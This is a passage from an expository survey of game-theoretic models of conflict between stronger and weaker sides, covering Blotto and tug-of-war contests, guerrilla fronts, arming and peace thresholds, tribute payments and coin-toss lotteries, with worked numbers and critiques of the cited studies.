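Roberson and Kvasov also ask what happens if unused resources keep some value. Suppose each of the 10 islands is worth as much as 20 ships kept for other work. The small side still sends all 25 of its ships, because on average each one brings in twice what it would be worth elsewhere. The large side sends only 50 of its 75, and the small side wins 2.5 islands on average. In this game, the stronger side is the first to hold back as the islands become less valuable. It starts keeping ships at home once an island is worth less than 45 ships, while the small side doesn't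 do so until an island is worth less than 5.

### When winnings are expensive to keep

A side that fights its battles one after another can save resources for later, and it may have an extra reason to do so if it must spend resources to keep what it wins. *Blotto Games with Costly Winnings*, by Nowik and Nowik, analyses a game in which the winner of each stage immediately sets aside a fixed amount for upkeep, and the chance of winning a stage follows the ratio form with m = 1.

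If a side has A units left and its rival has B, its equilibrium investment in a stage is

A × (value of this stage / value of all remaining stages) − fee × A / (A + B).

The side first divides its resources among the remaining stages according to their value. It then subtracts its expected fee, which is the fee multiplied by its chance of winning. The last stage has no fee, so both sides invest all they have left.

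Suppose the two claimants, with 25 and 75 ships, contest four equally valuable islands in turn. Each contest uses up the ships sent to it, and the winner of any of the first three islands must also set aside two ships as a garrison. If each side divides its fleet equally among the islands, the small side has 6.25 ships for the first island and the large side has 18.75. The small side subtracts 0.5 for its expected garrison and the large side subtracts 1.5, leaving 5.75 and 17.25. Each side therefore sends 23% of its fleet, so the small side's chance of winning the island is 25%.

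If the large side wins, it supplies the garrison, and the small side's share of the remaining ships rises to 25.7%. If the small side wins, its share falls to 23%. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 25%. The same happens at every stage, so the small side can expect to win one island in four. In general, the sides can expect A/(A + B) and B/(A + B) of the total value, where A and B are now the resources they start with. Each can guarantee itself that expected share whatever the other does.

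If the large side still sent 17.25 ships, the small side would do worse by skipping the first island and leaving its rival to face the garrison. It would have a 31% chance at each of the other three islands, or 0.93 islands on average, which is less than the one island it could expect without skipping. The garrisons make both sides more cautious by the same proportion and give the weaker side no special reason to wait.

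Nowik and Nowik prove this only for sides that have enough resources to never run out, which in this example means more than about 14.7 ships each. A side with so few resources that winning one battle could use them all up might behave differently.

The game grew out of work on nerve cells. At birth, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and they compete until only one remains. Neurons with a higher activation threshold, which need more stimulation before they fire, win more of these competitions. Irit Nowik had earlier modelled the process as a game between a group of neurons with high thresholds and a group with low ones. A neuron that wins a fibre has to keep supplying it, which leaves less for later competitions. If upkeep takes μ per stage, winning stage k out of n uses (n − k) × μ in total. With 100 fibres, the first win uses 99μ and the last uses nothing, so it is better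 to win late than early.

In the later game, both sides know about these fees and cut their early investments by the same proportion, so neither can expect more than its share of the cheap late wins. Winning late favors one side only if the two tend to win at different times.

### Spending more when victory is close

Klumpp studies a tug of war, in which a side wins the contest once it leads by a set number of battles. In equilibrium, each side spends the same fraction of its remaining budget as its rival does, so the odds are the same in every battle. That fraction depends on the score. The table shows what Klumpp's formulas give when one side has five times the other's budget, a lead of six battles wins and the decisiveness of each battle is 0.5.

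| Score | Part of remaining budget each side spends | Poorer side's chance of winning overall |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Richer side one win from victory | 6.8% | under 0.01% |
| Poorer side one win from victory | 38% | 45% |

When the poorer side is one win from victory, both sides spend more heavily on the next battle because no other battle matters as much. A win for the poorer side would end the contest, while a loss would reduce its overall chance of winning to 20%. Its extra spending doesn't improve its 31% chance of winning that battle, because the richer side increases its own spending in proportion.

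Klumpp confirmed this equilibrium numerically for decisiveness up to 0.5. At higher values, a poorer side close to victory could sometimes do better by departing from it, for example by putting everything it has left into one battle. How the sides divide their resources also depends on the scoring rule. Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon had earlier found that when the first side to reach a fixed number of wins takes the prize, both sides spread what they have left evenly over the battles that might remain, whatever the score.

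In a knockout tournament, the stronger side saves more of its effort for the final. Harbaugh and Klumpp (2004), in *Early round upsets and championship blowouts*, model two semi-finals, each between a favourite and an underdog, followed by a final. All four players have the same amount of effort to divide between the two rounds. If favourites are four times as able, they spend 40% of their effort in the semi-final, while underdogs spend 53%. Favourites save more because their next opponent is likely to be tougher than their first, whereas an underdog already faces one of the best players. This gives an underdog a 25% chance of reaching the final, compared with 20% if everyone spent equally. But an underdog that then meets the other favourite has less effort left than its opponent and wins only about 16% of the time.

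Harbaugh and Klumpp used American college basketball to test whether favourites hold back in one game to save energy for the next. Until 1969, teams in the national men's tournament played their regional semi-final and final on consecutive days. After the organisers added a rest day between them, favourites won their semi-finals by about five points more, and there were fewer upsets. The rest day came after the semi-final, so it can't have made players fresher for that game. The result fits the idea that favourites had been saving energy for the final, but it comes from a single change in one sport.

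### Two ways of fighting at once

A poorer side can also look for a kind of fighting in which wealth counts for less. In *Contests in two fronts*, de Miguel-Arribas, Morón-Vidal and colleagues model a conventional front with high decisiveness (5 in the main example), where a richer side does better than its share of resources would suggest, and a guerrilla front with low decisiveness (0.5 in the same example), where a poorer side does better than its share would suggest. Each side divides all its resources between the two fronts, and a side that wins both takes all the resources.

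If each side wins one front, the war is a draw. Under one rule, a draw restores the status quo and both sides get their resources back. Under the other, the winner of each front takes everything that both sides put into it.

When a draw restores the status quo, the model has an equilibrium only if the poorer side has more than about 78% of the richer side's resources. In that equilibrium, both sides put the same fraction of their resources into the conventional front. If they refight every draw until one side wins both fronts, the war is equivalent to a single contest with a decisiveness of 5.5. A side with 85 units of resources against 100 would win the war only 29% of the time.

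When a draw redistributes resources, there is an equilibrium only if the poorer side has less than about 79% as much as the richer one. The poorer side then puts everything into guerrilla war. If the sides start with 100 and 50, the richer one puts 91.4 into the conventional front, which it wins unopposed, and 8.6 into the guerrilla front. The poorer side wins the guerrilla front 71% of the time and ends up with 58.6; otherwise it loses everything. Its average result is 41.4, so it would rather not have fought, but dividing its forces would make its chances worse.

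De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues interpret the absence of an equilibrium to mean that nobody has an incentive to fight. On this interpretation, there is peace when inequality is large if a draw restores the status quo, and when inequality is small if a draw redistributes resources.

The payoff formulas of De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues contradict this. When the richer side has resources of 100, the poorer side has 50, and a draw restores the status quo, there is no equilibrium. But if the richer side puts 62 into the conventional front and 38 into the guerrilla front, it can expect at least 123 whatever the poorer side does, so it gains by fighting. When the resources are 100 and 85 and a draw leads to redistribution, putting 90 into the conventional front brings the richer side at least 109. De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues define peace as a situation in which neither side has an incentive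 to fight, so neither example counts as peace.

These cases have no pair of fixed plans that are best replies to each other. The same is true of the all-pay auction and the Blotto game, where the sides fight unpredictably instead of staying at peace. In the two-front model, fighting destroys nothing, so one side's loss is always the other's gain, and war usually benefits one of them. The thresholds of 78% and 79% mark where predictable fighting ends, rather than where all fighting ends.

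### Do weaker sides win by fighting differently?

The poorer side's move to the guerrilla front resembles what Arreguín-Toft (2001) calls an indirect approach in *How the Weak Win Wars*, a study of real wars. An indirect approach is meant to destroy the enemy's will to fight, for instance through guerrilla war or the bombing of civilians, whereas a direct approach is meant to destroy its armed forces. Arreguín-Toft argues that the strong side usually wins if both sides use the same approach, and the weak side usually wins if they use opposite ones.

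Arreguín-Toft classified wars fought since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, and halved the strong side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. Strong sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and weak sides won 63% of the wars in which they used opposite approaches. Same-approach wars lasted 2.69 years on average, and opposite-approach wars lasted 4.86 years. Arreguín-Toft thinks time favours the weak side because the public or rival leaders in the strong state expect a quick victory and lose patience.

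A summary by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) gives the number of wars behind nearly identical percentages in Arreguín-Toft's later book:

| | Wars | Strong side won | Weak side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Opposite approaches | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The evidence that weak sides succeed with an approach opposite to the strong side's is 14 victories in 22 wars. Weak sides also won about 35 wars in which both sides fought the same way, so most of their victories had some other cause. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, which makes the weak look more successful than they were.

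The change over time is also a problem for Arreguín-Toft's explanation. In the book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, weak sides won 11.8% of these wars between 1800 and 1849 and 51.2% between 1950 and 1999, a rise he attributes to the spread of guerrilla war. But according to the 2001 article, the share of wars with opposite approaches rose only from 5.9% to 22.2%. At the success rates in the table, that increase would add about 7 percentage points to the weak side's win rate, which rose by 39.

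Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that many records are incomplete and that the statistics can't establish a cause. The article therefore also examines the Vietnam War, in which the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam by this measure. North Vietnam's regular units lost their pitched battles so consistently that its leaders changed their methods. American forces did much worse against guerrillas.

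Like a weak side in the Blotto game, guerrillas give up ground they can't hold. This can hurt them badly, because they leave their families, farms and towns in enemy hands. An enemy willing to attack civilians or destroy the guerrillas' refuge may still win. In the Caucasus, Russian forces struggled against the Murids, who raided from mountain fortresses and hid in the forest. The Russians eventually felled much of Chechnya's forest, brought up heavy artillery and defeated them in 1859. Neither side in the Blotto game tires of the war, so the game also leaves out the impatience that matters so much in Arreguín-Toft's account.

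Other research is consistent with Arreguín-Toft's results. In *Managing asymmetric conflict*, Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues (2005) cite Rotte and Schmidt, who studied a large sample of battles and found that relative force size predicted victory poorly. Dunne and colleagues suggest that past investments often lock strong sides into one way of fighting, so challengers can choose methods the strong side hasn't prepared for.

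In their model, an unfamiliar way of fighting helps whichever side attacks while the other only defends. If both attack, the advantage cancels out. Suppose the strong side has put in 3 units of effort and the challengers, who would normally win 25% of the time, have put in 1. Unfamiliar methods worth another 0.8 units would raise the challengers' chance to 37.5% if the strong side only defended. Suppose the strong side would keep 90% of the prize's value if it won while defending, but only 75% if it won after both sides attacked. With these numbers, the challengers can safely go no higher than 0.8, because beyond that the strong side would do better to attack as well, and the challengers' chance would fall back to 25%.

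## When neither side arms, or only the stronger does

If both claimants in the running example kept their boats in harbour and had even chances of getting the islands, each would have an expected payoff of 50. That is far more than the 6.25 the weak side gets in the simultaneous game, and slightly less than the 56.25 the strong side gets.

Hirshleifer showed in 1989 that unarmed peace is never an equilibrium under the ratio form, because a side whose rival has no patrols can win everything with a hundredth of a unit. That amount costs the strong side 0.01 and the weak side 0.03, and it raises either side's expected winnings from 50 to 100.

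Submission also isn't stable when both sides choose at once. If the weak side sends nothing, the strong side has no reason to send more than a token patrol, say a hundredth of a unit. But the weak side's best reply to that patrol is about 0.57 units, which would win about 98% of the time. The strong side could keep the weak side out with 33.3 units when it moved first, but it wouldn't send that many if it expected the weak side to stay home anyway.

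Countries do sometimes live in peace or surrender without resisting, so Hirshleifer considered this a crucial flaw in the ratio form.

### When the first weapon isn't worth its price

Under the difference form, an unarmed side keeps some chance of winning, so its rival's first weapon is worth only a limited amount. If neither side has made any effort, a small extra unit raises a side's chance of winning by k/4 and its expected winnings by kV/4. No unit can ever add more than that, because effort counts most when the odds are even. A side with a unit cost of c therefore makes no effort, whatever the other side does, if

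kV/4 ≤ c.

This means that kV is at most 4 for the strong side, whose unit cost is 1, and at most 12 for the weak side, whose unit cost is 3. Neither side arms if kV is 4 or less, and only the strong side arms if kV is between 4 and 12. The table gives the results for a prize of 100.

| k | kV | Strong side's effort | Weak side's effort | Strong side's payoff | Weak side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
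| 0.04 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 22.0 | 0 | 63.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.12 | 12 | 19.1 | 0 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.16 | 16 | 16.5 | 0 | 76.8 | 6.7 |

When k is 0.04, the claimants are at peace because patrols do so little to improve their chances of winning. A claimant that sent 25 units against none would win 73% of the time, which would add 23 to its expected winnings but cost 25. Neither side would arm even if it expected the other to, so neither has to trust the other.

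When k is 0.08, the weak side submits because it is discouraged. It would stay unarmed even if the strong side couldn't see what it was doing, so this isn't strategic restraint. Submission still brings it 14.6, more than twice what it gets under the ratio form after spending 18.75 on patrols.

Corchón objected that results under the difference form depend on the units of effort, but these thresholds don't, as long as k and the unit costs change together. Counting patrols in half-units halves both k and c, so kV/c stays the same. The size of the prize does matter. If an oil discovery doubled the value of the islands, kV would rise from 4 to 8 and the strong side would start to arm. Under the ratio form, both sides would already be armed and would double their efforts.

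Hirshleifer also found that, under the difference form, two unequal sides with constant unit costs can't both settle on fixed positive efforts. At any given pair of efforts, an extra unit raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount, so it can't be just worth its cost to both sides if their costs differ. Dixit's 1987 analysis of favourites and underdogs appeared to assume that such an equilibrium exists, which Hirshleifer thought was a mistake. The equilibrium can exist if the marginal cost of effort rises.

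Ewerhart (2021) worked out the remaining cases in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*. There is always exactly one equilibrium, which can be insurgency or war as well as peace or submission.

The weak side keeps submitting after kV passes 12. By then the strong side has about 19 units of patrols at sea, and the weak side would have to outnumber them to make arming worthwhile. Under Ewerhart's conditions, it submits until kV reaches about 16.5. At 17 there is an insurgency, in which the strong side always sends 16.7 units, while the weak side sends nothing about 95% of the time and 23.9 units the rest. Either choice gives the weak side an expected payoff of 5.5. At 20, both sides vary their efforts unpredictably, which Ewerhart calls war.

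Cheaper weapons can therefore lead the weaker side to fight instead of submitting. If k is 0.08 and the weaker side's unit cost falls from 3 to 1, the two sides become equal and both fight. Ewerhart suggests the North American fur trade as a possible case, because it let Native Americans afford firearms from the early seventeenth century. More uncertainty lowers k, which has the opposite effect. Ewerhart's example is the regular ceasefire at nightfall in the Trojan War. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

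Success functions other than the difference form can also produce peace and submission, as long as a small force can't win everything. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe one that allows for draws. Each side's chance of winning is its own effort divided by s + x1 + x2, as if nature held s units of arms, and a draw splits the islands equally. With a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1 and 3, neither side arms if s is at least 50, and only the strong side arms if s is between 12.5 and 50.

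### When arming reduces what there is to win

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) considered sides that can either produce or arm. He argued that conflict need not follow, even if the sides meet only once and nobody enforces property rights. He calls the outcome full cooperation when neither side arms, partial cooperation when only one does, and conflict when both do. One side can therefore dominate the other in an outcome that still counts as cooperation.

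The arming condition in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's guns-and-butter model indicates when to expect each outcome. A side arms if

(rise in its chance of winning) × (joint output) > (its chance of winning) × (output it gives up).

Under the difference form, when neither side is armed, each has an even chance of winning, and a side's first unit of arms raises its chance by k/4. Neither side arms if k times joint output is at most twice what the less productive side gets from a unit of resources.

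In the earlier example, two sides have 50 units of resources each, and one produces four units of output per unit of resources while the other produces one. If neither side arms, they produce 250 units of output together.

- Neither side arms if k is at most 0.008.
- Only the unproductive side arms if k is between 0.008 and about 0.026.
- Both arm if k is higher.

With k = 0.01, the unproductive side puts 23.5 units into arms and wins 56% of the time. Its expected payoff is 126.5, compared with 100 for its rival. The productive side stays unarmed because it would have to give up four units of output for each unit of arms. This agrees with Skaperdas's finding that the more a side's resources can produce, the less power it has.

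A difference in wealth alone doesn't lead to partial cooperation here. If both sides are equally productive and have 70 and 30 units of resources, neither arms until k exceeds 0.02, and then both do. At k = 0.025, each puts 10 units into arms.

### When war destroys part of the output

In the models above, unarmed peace lasts because a small force can't win everything. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, show that it can last even if a small force wins everything within its reach. They keep the ratio form with m = 1, but assume that war destroys output and that an enemy can't reach all of it.

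The set-up is otherwise the guns-and-butter model, with total resources R, of which side i has Ri. Both sides decide at the same moment how much to arm and whether to declare war. If neither declares war, each keeps everything it has produced. If at least one does, three numbers determine what is left:

- A share σ of each side's output is secure, so its owner keeps it even after a defeat. The rest is contested, and the winner takes both sides' contested output.
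- War leaves only a share β of the secure output intact.
- Contested output suffers more, and only a share β × γ of it survives.

Arms are useless if both sides expect peace, so neither buys any. If both expect war, they arm equally, provided the poorer side can afford it. Side i can then expect

peace: Ri,

war: βγ(1 − σ)R/4 + βσRi,

surprise attack: βγ(1 − σ)R + βσRi.

The last term in the second and third lines is the surviving secure output. The first term in the third line is all the surviving contested output, which the attacker wins with a negligible force because its rival is unarmed. In a war that both sides expect, an even chance of winning halves this amount, and arming halves it again.

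Suppose that β is 0.9 and that γ and σ are both 0.5. Secure output then loses 10% in a war and contested output loses 55%. With the familiar resources of 70 and 30, the payoffs are:

| | Poor side (30) | Rich side (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 30 | 70 |
| War that both expect | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| Surprise attack on the other | 36 | 54 |

Both sides prefer peace to war. But if the rich side disarms, the poor side gains 6 by attacking it. The rich side can foresee this, so it won't stay unarmed, and the only equilibrium with fixed choices is war.

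For a side with resources of Ri out of 100, peace is better than war if

Ri ≥ 5.625 + 0.45 × Ri,

which means that it has at least about 10. It can resist the temptation of a surprise attack only if

Ri ≥ 22.5 + 0.45 × Ri,

which means that it has at least about 41. Unarmed peace is therefore self-enforcing only if the division of resources is between 41 to 59 and 59 to 41. A very poor side wouldn't want peace at all. With resources of 5 against 95, it can expect 7.6 from war and only 5 from peace.

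The gap between 10 and 41 is large because one side can surprise the other. In an earlier model by Beviá and Corchón, the sides choose between war and peace before they arm, so neither can catch the other unarmed.

Even with resources of 55 and 45, war remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack is better off arming and fighting. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that the two sides can talk beforehand and agree on the equilibrium that is better for both. The agreement needs no enforcement, because the side with 45 would get only 42.75 from a surprise attack.

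### Why the poorer side breaks the peace

An attacker gains what it can seize from its rival and loses whatever the war destroys at home, so the poorer side has more to gain and less to lose by attacking. With resources of 70 and 30, the poor side would seize 15.75 from the rich side and lose 9.75 of its own output, while the rich side would seize 6.75 and lose 22.75.

The same asymmetry makes poor sides fight hard in the paradox of power, but here it can prevent peace. The strong side may have to arm against a much poorer neighbour, even though both would be better off without arms.

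The result depends on both sides having the same share of secure output. Garfinkel and Syropoulos point out that the richer side may be the more aggressive if its own output is much safer, and mention Russia and Ukraine. In an extreme case, all of the rich side's output is secure and none of the poor side's is. The rich side would then seize 13.5 and lose 7 by attacking, while the poor side would find nothing to seize if it attacked.

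Peace is easier to keep when fighting is more destructive, because an attacker can seize less and loses more. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| | Contested output that survives war | Smallest share of resources at which the poorer side keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45% | 41% |
| War destroys more contested output (γ = 0.3) | 27% | 25% |
| War destroys more of all output (β = 0.7) | 35% | 27% |
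| More output is secure (σ = 0.8) | 45% | 32% |
| War destroys less contested output (γ = 0.7) | 63% | No division is peaceful |

In the last row, even equal sides would attack each other, because with 50 each, a surprise attack would bring 54. If war destroyed nothing, no division of resources would be peaceful, no matter how much of the output was secure.

Secure property helps because it leaves less for the poorer side to seize, but it also protects the attacker's own output. If war does no damage to secure output (β = 1), the two effects cancel and the poorer side needs a share of exactly γ, whatever σ is.

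*The Costs of Conflict* cites work by Amegashie and Runkel in which a desire for revenge can similarly make conflict less likely, because fighting would lead to greater losses later.

War can also be costly because it interrupts trade. Garfinkel and Syropoulos extend their model to two sides that make different goods and can exchange them only in peacetime. Unarmed peace is then possible even if war destroys nothing, but only if at least three-quarters of output is secured, however large the gains from trade. If the two goods are moderately good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2), the minimum is about 83%, and at that level only equal sides can maintain unarmed peace.

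Diminishing returns in production have a weaker effect. They widen the range of resource divisions that support peace, but can't create such a range where none would otherwise exist. If output in the original example grows with the square root of the resources put into it, the poorer side needs only 32% of the resources for peace to hold, instead of 41%.

### Giving the poorer side more to lose

A rich side might try to keep the peace by giving some of its resources to the poor side before either chooses whether to arm. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that the poor side promises nothing in return and could use the gift to attack.

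With resources of 70 and 30, the rich side has to give the poor side 10.9. The poor side then has 40.9, which is just enough to make a surprise attack unprofitable. The rich side keeps 59.1, much more than the 37.1 it could expect from war. It could achieve the same balance by destroying some of its own resources, but both sides do better with a transfer.

A transfer works only if some division of resources would be peaceful without a transfer. In the original example, such a division exists only if γ is at most about 0.61. Above that, equal sides would attack each other, so no transfer can help.

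The rich side must also be willing to make the gift. With the original numbers, it prefers war if the poor side has less than about 1.2% of the resources, because the gift would have to be so large. More secure property can make it less willing. If only 20% of output is secure, the rich side will give at any division of resources. If 80% is secure, it refuses when the poor side has less than about 9%, because although the necessary gift is smaller, war is also less dangerous for the rich side.

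### Whether a tiny force would really win

The threat of a surprise attack depends on the assumption that a negligible force can defeat an unarmed country and seize all its contested output. Garfinkel and Syropoulos test this assumption by giving each side some old weapons in proportion to its resources. These weapons are free to use and as effective as new ones, so an attacker needs a substantial force.

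Their formulas give these results for the original example:

| Old weapons, relative to each side's resources | Poor side's payoff from a surprise attack (resources of 30) | Share of resources it needs to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 41% |
| 1% | 30.3 | 31% |
| 10% | 22.7 | 13% |

Even a few old weapons make a large difference. When the rich side has none, the poor side needs almost no arms to win. When old weapons amount to 10% of resources, the poor side's best choice is to make another 6 units, and it wins only 56% of the time. With resources of 70 and 30, it now prefers to keep the peace. The assumption about tiny forces therefore makes peace look much more fragile than it would be between countries with modest armouries. But a peace that depends on old weapons is an armed peace, even if neither side makes new ones.

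If war destroys nothing, old weapons don't meaningfully help. A large enough stock of them can stop both sides from making more, but each side then expects to get as much from fighting as from keeping its own output. Garfinkel and Syropoulos call this result trivial.

Another assumption makes unarmed peace look more secure than it may be. In the basic model, a surprise attack is as destructive as a war between two armed sides, even though the victim can't resist. If an unopposed attack destroyed nothing, unarmed peace would collapse at every division of resources. For example, a side with resources of 45 would get 72.5 from attacking and 45 from peace. Garfinkel and Syropoulos acknowledge the problem and find the assumption more reasonable when both sides have old weapons. They also suggest letting destruction increase with the amount of arms. They expect this would change the thresholds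 but not the main conclusions, though they don't work it out.

Timing also matters, because if both sides see each other's arms before choosing between war and peace, they may no longer want to fight. With resources of 70 and 30 and no old weapons, each side would put 8.3 into arms if it expected war. In peace, each would keep its remaining output. The poor side would then get 19.1 from fighting and 21.7 from peace, while the rich side would get 37.1 from fighting and 61.7 from peace. Both would call off the war, but if they knew this in advance, they would choose different amounts of arms. At this division of resources, neither unarmed peace nor war is stable, and Garfinkel and Syropoulos think the sides would probably arm unpredictably.

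## Paying the other side, or drawing lots, instead of fighting

Peace is easier to buy if neither side can take the other by surprise. Beviá and Corchón (2009), in *Peace agreements without commitment*, model two countries that act in this order:

1. Either side may give the other some of its resources.
2. Both choose between war and peace, and there is war if at least one chooses it.
3. If there is war, each side decides how much of its resources to put into arms.
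4. The winner takes everything that is left.

Because nobody enforces promises, a side can accept a gift and then declare war. A gift therefore prevents war only if it leaves the receiver with no reason to fight.

### Paying a poorer side to stay at home

Suppose m = 1, and let k be the part of both sides' arms that a war uses up. The winner recovers the rest. The two sides hold R between them, the poor side holds R2, and they arm with G1 and G2. The poor side's expected payoff from war is then

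p2 × (R − k × (G1 + G2)) = p2 × R − k × G2,

because p2 is G2 / (G1 + G2). A very poor side arms with everything it has, so G2 = R2. The rich side's best reply brings their combined arms to √(R × R2 / k). This gives the poor side a √(k × R2 / R) chance of winning and an expected payoff of

√(k × R × R2) − k × R2.

The poor side attacks if this is more than R2, which it would keep in peace. Adding k × R2 to both sides, squaring and dividing by R2 gives k × R > (1 + k)² × R2, or

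R2 / R < k / (1 + k)².

Beviá and Corchón reach the same condition. They also show that the rich side never gains by attacking here. A poor side doesn't gain either if it can afford all the arms it wants, or if both sides have to spend everything they have on arms.

If k is 1, war uses up all the arms, as in the guns-and-butter model, and the poor side attacks if it holds less than a quarter of the total. The table shows what happens when the two sides hold 100 units between them.

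| Poor side holds | Poor side's payoff from war | Smallest payment that keeps the peace | Rich side's payoff from war | Rich side keeps in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 24 | 81 | 75 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 15 | 46.8 | 75 |
| 20 | 24.7 | 5 | 30.6 | 75 |
| 30 | 25 | none | 25 | 70 |

If the rich side gives 15 units to a poor side that has 10, the poor side ends up with 25, which is at least as much as it could expect from war. The rich side keeps 75 instead of the 46.8 it could expect from war.

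A gift that is too small is worse for the rich side than none. If the rich side gave only 10, the poor side would have 20 and would still attack, but better armed. The rich side could then expect only 30.6.

A side with 1 unit would need 24 to keep the peace. The rich side would rather fight, because it would win nine times in ten and expect 81. When k is 1, payment fails in this way if the poor side holds less than about 1.8% of the total. For other values of k, the limit is at most 2.9%.

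In the model from *Inequality and conflict* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2020), the rich side can also secure peace by destroying some of its own wealth. A rich side with 90 units facing a rival with 10 would have to destroy 60 of them, and would do better to fight.

### Cheap wars and lucky wars

With m = 1, a poor side attacks less readily when war uses up less. If k is 0.1, the winner gets most of the arms back, so the rich side puts in all 90 of its units. The poor side then wins one time in ten and expects 9 from war, less than the 10 it already has. If k is 1, the rich side arms much less, and the poor side wins about 32% of the time.

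The poor side is more aggressive when luck matters more. At a decisiveness of 0.5, a side with 30 units facing one with 70 could expect 33.3 from war if k is 1. The rich side can prevent war by paying the poor side 3.3, which leaves it with 66.7 instead of the 33.3 it would get from war.

No payment prevents war if fighting uses up almost nothing and the decisiveness, m, is not 1. When m is 0.5, both sides put everything into arms, and the side with 30 units expects to end up with 39.6. It would stop wanting war only if a payment made the two holdings nearly equal, and the rich side won't give up that much because it expects 60.4 from fighting. When m is 2, the rich side attacks, because its 70 units bring it an expected 84.5. Paying it tribute would only make it stronger and its next attack more profitable.

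### When the weaker side pays

The poor side can end up paying the rich side if the rich side is also better at fighting. Suppose each unit of the rich side's arms counts twice, k is 0.1 and m is 1. With holdings of 70 and 30, both sides would put everything into a war. The rich side would expect to end up with 74.1 and the poor side with 15.9. Since 74.1 is more than the 70 it already holds, the rich side attacks unless the poor side pays it not to.

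A tribute of 10 is enough to prevent war. The rich side then has 80, which is also what it could expect from attacking a rival with 20, and the poor side keeps 20 instead of 15.9. A side that started with only 18 would not have to pay, because its rival would have 82 and could expect only 81.1 from war.

A side with superior arms doesn't always demand tribute. If each side can afford all the arms it wants, their expected payoffs from war add up to half of what they hold together, so the rich side would risk more than it could win.

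Paying tribute isn't strategic restraint, because the weaker side gives up part of the prize instead of reducing its effort.

### Tribute in history

Beviá and Corchón list many rulers who bought peace. Rome gave the Gothic leader Alaric 5,000 pounds of gold and 30,000 pounds of silver to end a siege, and its eastern provinces paid Attila 13,000 pounds of gold between 440 and 450. Song China sent the neighbouring Tangut and Liao empires gold, silk and tea. In each case a rich, settled state paid a poorer neighbour, as the model predicts when the two sides fight about equally well.

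In eleventh-century Spain, Christian kingdoms extorted tribute from Moorish ones. Two centuries earlier, the payments had gone the other way. This reversal fits the idea that the militarily weaker side pays tribute to the stronger, although the paper gives no figures for either side's wealth or fighting skill.

Some payments did little to keep the peace. Alaric sacked Rome in 410 even though he had been paid. The Byzantine emperor Justinian and the Persian king Chosroes agreed on an "everlasting" peace that broke down within about ten years, though Beviá and Corchón count a later five-year truce between them as a success. They also mention the concessions that Britain and France made to Hitler in the 1930s. In the model, a concession fails if it strengthens the receiver but still leaves it better off fighting, but the paper doesn't establish that this is why the concessions to Hitler failed.

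These examples are weak tests. Somebody paid in each of them, so they can't show how often rich states with poor neighbours stayed at peace without paying. Many of the rulers had also dealt with each other before and may have kept their word to protect their reputations. Beviá and Corchón acknowledge this and offer their model as an explanation that doesn't rely on reputation alone.

### Whether one payment leads to another

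Beviá and Corchón find that war occurs in exactly the same cases with two periods as with one, even though a side that is paid in the first period could demand more in the second. In their two-period version, each side receives its resources again in the second period unless it lost a war in the first.

Suppose the rich side holds 90 and the poor side holds 10 in each period, with k at 1. In the second period, the rich side will pay the poor side 15. If the poor side attacks in the first period, it fights for two periods' worth of resources and expects to get 34.7. If it waits, it gets 10 in the first period and 25 in the second, or 35 in total. The prospect of the later payment is therefore just enough to keep the peace in the first period without a payment then.

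This answers only part of the objection. The model assumes that neither side can save resources between periods, so the receiver can't use one gift to arm for its next demand. It also assumes that both sides know everything about each other. Beviá and Corchón concede that without this knowledge, an offer might reveal that the payer was afraid to fight, and so encourage larger demands.

### Tossing a coin

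Some prizes are hard to divide. If the islands had to go to one claimant, the two could still avoid the cost of patrols by tossing a coin and accepting the result. In *Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) study such coin tosses, assuming that both sides must abide by the toss once they have agreed to it.

In the running example, a fair coin is worth 50 to each side. The weak side would accept it, but the strong side expects 56.25 from the contest and refuses. If the weak side's unit cost is c and the strong side's is 1, the strong side accepts only if

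100 × c² / (1 + c)² ≤ 50,

which means a cost ratio of up to about 2.4.

A weighted lottery would solve the problem. Both sides gain from any draw that gives the strong side a chance of winning between 56.25% and 93.75%. A draw that gives the strong side a 75% chance is worth as much to each side as dividing the islands 75 to 25, and it gives the weak side far more than it could gain by moving first.

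Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that the oracle at Delphi worked somewhat like a coin toss for the Greek city-states, which abided by its answers while the states were similar in strength. By the third century BCE, when Greece had become more unified, people consulted it mainly on religious and personal matters. The oracle is meant as an illustration, and their example of a dispute between Athens and Sparta is hypothetical.

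Their experiment is a better test. At an American university, 180 students competed in pairs for a prize of 100 under the ratio form with m = 1. In some sessions, each unit the strong player spent counted four times as much as a unit the weak player spent, and in others one and a half times as much. In half the sessions, the pair could agree to a coin toss before each contest, and they fought if either player refused. Each session lasted 30 rounds, and after 15 rounds the players swapped roles and changed partners.

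The strong player should always refuse the coin at four to one, where it expects 64 from the contest, and always accept it at one and a half to one, where it expects 36.

| | Strength 4 to 1 | Strength 1.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong players who refused the coin | 60% | 33% |
| Weak players who refused the coin | 6% | 13% |
| Contests that took place, predicted | 100% | 0% |
| Contests that took place, actual | 63% | 40% |
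| Prize left after both players' spending, no coin available | 54.8 | 44.9 |
| Prize left after both players' spending, coin available | 76.1 | 75.8 |

The coin prevented more fights between players of similar strength, as predicted, but it also prevented over a third of those between very unequal players. Almost all the savings came from avoided fights, since players who did fight spent about as much as those who had no coin to toss.

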